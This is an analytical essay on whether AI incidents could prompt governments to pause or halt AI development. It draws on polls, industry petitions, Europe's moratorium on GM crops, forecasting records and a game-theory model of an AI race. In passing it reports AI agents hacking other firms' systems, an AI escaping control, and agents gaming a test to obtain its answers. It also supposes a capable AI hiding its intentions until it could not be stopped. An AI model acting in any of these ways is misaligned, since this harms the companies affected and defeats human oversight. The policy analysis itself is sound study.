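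Pew's figures hardly moved between 2023 and 2026, but Gallup's did. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). The 2026 rise was largest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%, and the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points. This suggests that worry about jobs is one source of the new unease, although the survey did not ask people why they had changed their minds.

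The teenage suicides and the Grok scandal may have affected public opinion even though Pew's measure of concern about AI has stayed flat since 2023, because people who already said they were more concerned than excited had no stronger answer to give. The release of ChatGPT may have made the public more willing to listen to calls for a halt, but people still had to argue for one.

### Warnings from inside the industry

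The first widely publicised call for a halt came in March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's release. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter argued that companies were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control, but it cited no accident.

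No leading laboratory paused, and no government forced one to. The letter did give the public a simple step 4 proposal to support. It is impossible to say how much of the later support for a pause the letter created, because pollsters had little reason to ask about a pause before someone had proposed one.

Later warnings are harder to separate from incidents. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a petition, according to the OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development*. They asked the American government to support ways of deliberately controlling the pace of advanced AI, a milder request than a halt. Their stated worry was that AI might outpace human oversight in future, but coverage of the petition also discussed a recent case of AI escaping control, according to the OECD's software-generated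 summary. The petition is therefore not a clear example of pressure without an incident.

In September, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Such calls are unusual because a slowdown could cost the leaders money, which should make the calls more believable, but most Americans distrust these leaders. Respondents to a Quinnipiac poll that month preferred slowing down to stopping. That is roughly what one would expect if the leaders had persuaded them, but Quinnipiac has no earlier figures to show whether opinion changed.

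On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, but Anthropic was among the firms that had disclosed AI agents hacking into other companies' systems, and those incidents may still have influenced its thinking. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

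### How Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops

Governments have imposed a much wider halt without an accident in the technology itself. The European Union authorised no new genetically modified (GM) crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although nobody had shown that an approved GM food had harmed anyone. This halt was close to step 4. It stopped new approvals across a whole class of technology, but farmers could still grow the few varieties already on the market.

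People call the moratorium "de facto" because no law declared it. New approvals needed the support of a large majority of governments, so a few governments could block them. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain.

Campaigners had opposed genetic engineering since the 1980s, but they reached far more people after American GM soya began to arrive in late 1996. Traders had mixed it with ordinary soya, an ingredient in much processed food, so shoppers could not tell whether they were eating it. Supermarkets that removed GM ingredients from their own products lost little, because conventional crops were still available and GM food offered shoppers no obvious benefit.

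The shipments also came when BSE, or mad cow disease, had weakened public trust in food regulators. The disease had spread through British cattle in the 1980s, and ministers spent years assuring people that beef was safe. In March 1996 they admitted that it had probably passed to humans. The human form eventually killed 178 people in Britain. Officials and scientists were soon giving similar assurances about GM food, and many people no longer believed them, even though BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification.

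BSE probably made an existing campaign against GM products much more persuasive, especially in Britain. Denmark and Germany had argued about genetic engineering well before 1996, and in April 1997 about 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM products, four years before Austria found its first infected cow. The United States, where food regulators had suffered no comparable scandal, accepted the same crops with little resistance, which supports the idea that trust in regulators mattered. But American farmers also profited from the new seeds, and American campaigners were weaker, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of trust.

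The killing of George Floyd had a similar effect on face recognition. In both cases, an event in another field discredited the people who would supervise or use a technology. The event that leads to a halt in AI may therefore not be an AI incident. If a government were caught hiding the risks of a medicine, for example, people could stop believing its assurances about an AI model.

Approvals resumed after the labelling and tracing rules took effect, so gradual regulation replaced the suspension. The dispute continued over what farmers could grow. When the EU let countries opt out of growing GM crops in 2015, 17 of its 28 members did so for their whole territory.

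### When an incident adds to existing pressure

In both the data-centre votes and the GM moratorium, people could refuse something without giving up much, and they had an institution that could refuse it for them. Voters had a ballot paper or a zoning board, and European campaigners had governments that could block an approval. Each electricity bill or cargo of soya also renewed the complaint. New model releases likewise renew unease about AI in general, but people have no equivalent of a zoning board through which to refuse them. That may be why a few months of anger about data centres kept them out of whole towns, while three years of majority concern about AI and repeated warnings from insiders have not led any government to halt its development.

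Distrust is common to all these cases, but it cannot explain why they differ, because people distrust AI companies at least as much as they distrust data centre developers.

When pressure already exists, an incident can give campaigners a better argument or politicians a reason to act sooner, as Fukushima did in Germany and the Hugging Face incident did for Bernie Sanders. An incident comes closer to creating the pressure when no campaign, proposal or rising trend preceded it. The Cruise collision fits only partly, because San Francisco was already divided over driverless cars.

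The distinction affects how researchers should measure an incident's effect. If opinion was already moving, the right comparison is with where it would have been anyway:

effect of the incident = level after it − level expected from the earlier trend

Opposition to local data centres rose by 11.8 points in about four months, or 3 points a month. Suppose a fire at a data centre had made national news just after Annenberg's second survey, and a third survey three months later had found 70% opposed. The earlier trend alone would have taken opposition from 61% to about 70% by then, so the estimated effect of the fire would be zero. Comparing only the second and third surveys would attribute the whole 9-point rise to the fire.

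Given the confidence interval for the earlier rise, the expected figure would be anywhere from about 66% to 73%, and two surveys are too few to show whether the rise was steady or about to level off. Pollsters would need several polls from before an incident to tell whether it had changed the trend. They have begun to collect these on data centres but have hardly started on support for a halt to AI development.

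## How well can these shifts be forecast?

Even after an incident, it is hard to work out how opinion would have changed without it. A forecaster also has to predict whether an incident will happen, whom people will blame and whether a government will be able to act. Forecasters have almost no track record of predicting the whole sequence, though they have some for parts of it.

### A forecast in four steps

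Suppose the question is whether an AI incident will lead a government to suspend a whole class of AI (step 4 of the response scale) within a year. A serious enough incident must occur, and it must dominate the news. People must then blame the technology, and a body with the power to impose a halt must adopt one that is ready. The chance of all four is a product:

P(halt) = P(incident) × P(news, given the incident) × P(blame, given both) × P(adoption, given all three)

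With invented inputs, this gives:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018, or 1.8%

Doubling the last two factors gives:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072, or 7.2%

Two forecasters who agree about incidents and news coverage can therefore differ fourfold on the chance of a halt, with one putting it at 1.8% a year and the other at 7.2%. If those chances stayed the same every year, they would add up to 17% and 53% over a decade. Disagreement about the first factor, the chance of a qualifying incident, can make less difference, because even certainty that one would occur would raise the 1.8% only to 3%.

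The steps are related, so a forecaster must estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. A story about a machine out of control is more newsworthy than one about a careless user, so people probably blame the technology more often in incidents that dominate the news. Suppose people blame it in 10% of all incidents but 30% of the prominent ones. A forecaster who used the 10% would get an overall probability of 0.6% instead of 1.8%. The last step also depends on the earlier ones, since a legislature is probably more willing to adopt a halt when voters already blame the technology.

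In 2023, the forecasting website Metaculus brought together professional forecasters and specialists for a two-day workshop to evaluate AI policies. They thought meaningful American action before 2027 was unlikely, but less so if an AI incident happened first. They defined "meaningful" as reducing existential risk by more than a trivial amount, which makes the forecast almost impossible to score.

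Multiplying also covers only one route to a halt, so a forecast of all halts would have to add the others. For example, voters banned data centres without an accident, and officials restricted two Anthropic models over a weakness that had no public victim. Long chains can also make the estimate too low, because each extra step multiplies it by another fraction. It helps to estimate the final probability directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart.

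### Which steps are easier to predict

Some inputs to a forecast change slowly or are public. The yearly number of recorded AI incidents has been rising, partly because of how databases collect them. A forecaster can read bills such as the Sanders–Casar proposal and look up which officials have the power to suspend a permit, control an export or withdraw a model from the market.

How likely a qualifying incident is depends on how serious it has to be. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected in May and June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event does happen,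 the experts thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031:

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

That is 3–4% a year, far below the invented 0.6, which would suit a much less serious incident. The later factors would also differ, because a disaster on this scale would almost certainly dominate the news and put a legislature under more pressure to act. A forecaster should therefore work through the chain separately for small and large incidents and combine the results.

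The timing of an incident and who it hurts are much harder to predict. The panel most often expected a major event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. After a power grid failure, investigators might take weeks to decide whether the model, the company that installed it or the grid's operator was responsible. But parents whose children were harmed by an AI system could be speaking to legislators before any investigation had finished.

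Competing news is another source of forecast error. In Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* question, 28% of Americans named an economic problem in July 2026, 38% in August and 31% in September. The same AI incident might have held people's attention less well in August than in July.

### The forecasting record

Forecasters usually score yes-or-no predictions with the Brier score:

(forecast − outcome)²

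The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Metaculus publishes a combined forecast from its users on each question. Two users, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), asked in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* whether companies would do so before 2025 because of dangerous capabilities. The answer was no for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (Metaculus, 2024) asked whether any of the three would announce a pause on large training runs before 2026, and none did.

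People can also bet real money on such questions at Polymarket, where the price of a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens serves as a probability. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) gives a price from 10 October.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Score or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company pauses all large training runs before 2026 | 2.5%, Metaculus, mid-2025 | None did | 0.0006 |
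| Anthropic pauses training by the end of October 2026 | 40%, Polymarket, 10 October | No pause announced by then | 0.16 |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | 2%, median of 421 forecasters | About 0.6% | 1.4 points too high |
| The same | 1.15%, Metaculus | About 0.6% | 0.5 points too high |

On 30 November, a month after the Polymarket deadline, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model. The traders may have been right that the company was close to a pause, but that doesn't improve their Brier score.

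The excellent score in the first row is weak evidence of skill. Every yes-or-no question here ended in "no", so a person who always answered 0% would have scored better than anyone, and only a halt would expose that person's mistake. For the same reason, each year without a halt does little to show which of the two invented forecasts is better. Someone who started out thinking 1.8% and 7.2% equally likely to be right would need about 41 such years to conclude that the lower figure was ten times as likely.

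Forecasts of public attention have a more informative record, because the share of people who name an issue can turn out higher or lower than predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom worked in AI or had studied it. They were close on several tests of AI ability, predicting 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems when the best result was 40.7%. They predicted $16 billion in yearly revenue for three AI companies, about half the actual $30.4 billion. But their median forecast of the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem was about three times the actual figure. The forecast on Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* was also too high, by a smaller margin.

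Three-quarters of the forecasters in the survey thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results. People who worry about AI and read about it every day may find it hard to imagine how rarely others think of it. They also write much of the material on warning shots, so their forecasts of a public outcry should probably be discounted. The AI Futures Project's staff are known for expecting rapid and dangerous progress, yet according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they did particularly well on this question.

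Forecasts for the next few years predict a large increase. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) put the share naming technology in January 2028 at 19.3% in one reading and 11.7% in another. Even the lower figure is almost 19 times the 2025 result. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, expected only 2% for December 2026, with a range of 1–7%.

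### Forecasts of a halt that are still open

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also estimated when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Experts who expected an early restriction cited the EU's new enforcement powers and Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected a later one thought that companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

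In the survey, which closed on 10 June, the experts gave even odds that one kind of step 3 measure would be in place by 2030. Two days later, the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls were similar to that measure but didn't count because the models had already been released. They don't make the forecast wrong, but they show how much the odds depend on the exact wording of the question.

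Traders had little idea how long the controls would last. Four days in, they gave a 49% chance that the government would lift them by the end of June, according to CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026). The controls lasted about two weeks. Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17?* (2026) shows that by 1 July traders treated the return of Mythos 5 to American customers as certain.

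Forecasters consider broader halts less likely. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10% chance that the government would have this power over the deployment of the most advanced AI before 2028. A play-money market on Manifold implied a 23% chance of an enforced international moratorium before 2034. An earlier list in Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* gave a 5% chance of an international pause being in effect at the start of 2028.

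Some of these prices reflect very few opinions. Manifold's *Will a country ban advanced AI systems before 2027?* showed 20%, but people had traded only 132 units of play money on it. Another Manifold market, *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*, listed a 22% chance that at least 1% of Americans would name technology as the top problem in 2025, and the same chance that at least 2% would. If both prices were right, a result between 1% and 2% would have been impossible. Serious traders would have corrected this, so there were probably none.

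Annual predictions by commentators add little evidence on this question. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among 69 graded forecasts, but most concern research and business. State of AI Report (2026) graded a forecast that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 elections as partly correct before the November results were known. Even now, the forecast is hard to grade clearly because "sways" is too vague.

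### When disasters led to international agreements

If opinion and betting markets have too short a record, older disasters are the obvious alternative. The newsletter The Option Space studied when warning shots led countries to sign agreements. It defined warning shots broadly to include accidents, discoveries, and demonstrations of what a technology could do.

| Warning shot | International result | What helped or was missing |
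|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No new treaty, but voluntary safety reviews from 1982 | No harm across borders |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout abroad, a clear source and an existing nuclear agency |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Substitutes, a UN framework and American support |
| SARS, 2003 | Stronger reporting rules, 2005 | Countries revised existing rules |
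| Ebola, 2014 | No new binding agreement | Calls for coordination went no further |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic agreement, 2025 | Disputed origin and rivalry between the US and China |

The Option Space identifies five conditions that make an agreement more likely: the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, a solution is available, and there is already an institution with technical expertise and the standing to convene governments.

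After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency could call a meeting that both sides in the Cold War would attend, because the Soviet Union was already a member. The agency also had experts and treaty lawyers on its staff. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but led only to a non-binding action plan.

Some effects of an accident can also take years to appear. Three Mile Island led American power companies to set up an institute that inspected plants and compared their performance. When Chernobyl happened seven years later, nuclear operators responded by founding a worldwide association modeled on that institute. A forecast covering only the first year after Three Mile Island would have missed this.

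But most of these agreements were gradual. One Chernobyl convention required countries to notify each other of accidents and the other arranged assistance, and neither closed a reactor. Only the ozone treaty led to drastic regulation. Countries have since phased out 98% of the substances it covers, compared with 1990 levels. Chemists had proposed in 1974 that these substances could damage the ozone layer, and the industry had lobbied against regulation for a decade. By the time of the treaty, the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable alternatives, so it had reason to support a phase-out. As with the nuclear phase-outs, a substitute made the drastic measure easier to accept.

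AI meets few of the five conditions. No international body combines technical expertise with the authority to bring rival governments together, the cause of an AI failure may be unclear, as in the power grid example, and the United States and China are competing. The Option Space therefore expects narrow responses to particular incidents, but it describes its conclusions as a rough map and not a predictive model. That caution is justified because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the six cases cover at most six of them.

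### The argument that AI is different

Some campaigners reject the comparison with oil spills and reactor accidents. They argue that politicians could wait after those accidents because their own lives were not at stake, whereas a single AI catastrophe could kill everyone, and there might be no smaller one first. In their view, leaders who understood this would act before a disaster, as they do when war threatens. These campaigners prefer to compare AI to nuclear weapons. Governments understood how destructive these would be before anyone had detonated one, and after 1945 both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted disarmament.

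That example is less encouraging than it sounds, because the two countries failed to agree on terms and went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. A government can fully understand a danger and still decide that falling behind is worse. Another objection is that most people's beliefs about a danger are emotional, and that abstract predictions seldom change them.

Another argument is that alarming but survivable incidents could be rare, because a weak system could not do enough damage to frighten people, and a highly capable one might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Others expected AI agents to embezzle money or manipulate users long before any could seize power. The Hugging Face incident supports this second view, since the agents were only trying to obtain the answers to a test. But most of the public seems to have missed it, so such incidents can occur without alarming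 most people.

These arguments would change the forecast in opposite directions, and the historical cases cannot show which is right. Identifying the factor each argument affects is more useful. The last factor should be higher than in past disasters if leaders fear for their own lives, and the third should be lower if the cause is hard to establish.

### When a halt would suit rival countries

People often expect no halt to AI development because they think any country that stopped would lose the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this using a game theory model in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes victory more likely but carries a 15% risk of losing control, which would be ruinous for both.

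They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the cost of losing control, C, against it. W is how much better it is to win than to lose, from 0 to 1, and σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. For two equally capable states, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause if:

C ≥ 0.5 × (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1

If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.2, the threshold is about 0.76, which means each state has to think that losing control would be at least three-quarters as bad as winning would be good. With the same inputs, a second formula gives a threshold of about 2.2 for a state to pause even if its rival kept racing.

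There are four possible situations:

- Below both thresholds, the two states race.
- Above both, they both pause.
- In between, a mutual pause and a mutual race are each stable, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to stop.
- If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the one behind keeps racing.

This answers the claim that a moratorium can never be in a country's interest. It also suggests that governments might grow steadily more worried for years without changing course, then shift suddenly when one more incident brings them to the threshold.

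An incident could also change the thresholds. If it convinced governments that superintelligence was within reach, σ would fall. Halving σ to 0.1 raises the first threshold from 0.76 to 1.6 and the second from 2.2 to 8.9. The incident could therefore speed up the race even though it made AI look more dangerous.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of an AI catastrophe is rising. They cite open letters, polls from 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the institutes that governments later set up. This is their weakest evidence, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and a poll of citizens doesn't measure how a government weighs catastrophe against defeat. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but anyone can check the paper's mathematics.

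The model also includes only two choices, pausing and racing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a third option, developing AI with more attention to safety, would be more realistic. That option is gradual regulation, which most Americans prefer to a halt when pollsters offer both.

### Why past cases mislead

Famous disasters are a biased sample. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists twelve events or kinds of event from other technologies and credits ten of them with contributing to new rules, institutions or restrictions. In the AI incident databases, fewer than 1% of incidents are known to have led a government to stop something. Most of that difference must come from how people choose the cases, since lists of famous disasters leave out the accidents people forgot.

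Hindsight also affects how researchers classify a case. The Reagan administration strongly opposed regulation, so a researcher in 1984 would probably have called American politics unfavourable to an ozone treaty. The Option Space was written after the administration had championed such a treaty, so it could call the politics favourable. Outcomes are open to interpretation too. AI Impacts describes Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops as still in place, although the EU resumed approvals in 2004.

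AI Impacts links that moratorium to Dolly the cloned sheep and mad cow disease, though it rates both as having low relevance to modified crops. If the first step of the chain counted only AI incidents, it would miss similar events from outside AI.

AI changes faster than reactors or tankers did, so even a good estimate goes out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that both groups underestimated AI progress on three tests. If they make the same mistake again, serious incidents could come sooner than they expect. Dependence on AI is also growing, which would make a broad halt more disruptive and the last factor smaller.

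### What to watch

A forecaster can still update the four factors as evidence arrives. The changes below are judgements about direction only, because there are too few cases to estimate their size.

| Indicator | Factor affected | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports that companies must file with regulators | Incident | More reports of the same severity would raise it. More reports because of a new duty would not. |
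| Share of people who have heard of an incident | News | A low share a week later would lower it. |
| Official findings about the cause | Blame | A flaw common to many models would raise it. One firm's negligence would lower it. |
| Share choosing "stop" when a slowdown is also on offer | Adoption | A rise of more than about 4 points in the same poll would raise it. |
| Share naming AI as the country's top problem | Adoption | A lasting rise to 5% or more would raise it, since politicians would have more to lose. |
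| Legal power to suspend training or internal use | Adoption | A new power would raise it. A court ruling that research is exempt would lower it. |
| Support for a halt from a large AI company | Adoption | Active support would raise it, as DuPont's did for the ozone treaty. |
| Talks between the US and China on checking compliance | Adoption of an international halt | A workable method would raise it, because each side would need less trust. |

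Some indicators would change the type of halt to expect. A law that let an agency suspend one company's model would make step 3 more likely, but it might make step 4 less likely, because officials could satisfy the public without stopping other companies.

Suppose Congress gave an agency the power to suspend all large training runs, and a forecaster raised the last factor from 0.2 to 0.4. The yearly chance of a halt would go from 1.8% to 3.6%. If an incident then happened and dominated the news, the first two factors would both become 1, and the chance would rise to 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. A finding that the technology was at fault would raise it to 40%. Most of the increase would come after the incident, when a forecast would be useful for perhaps a few more weeks.
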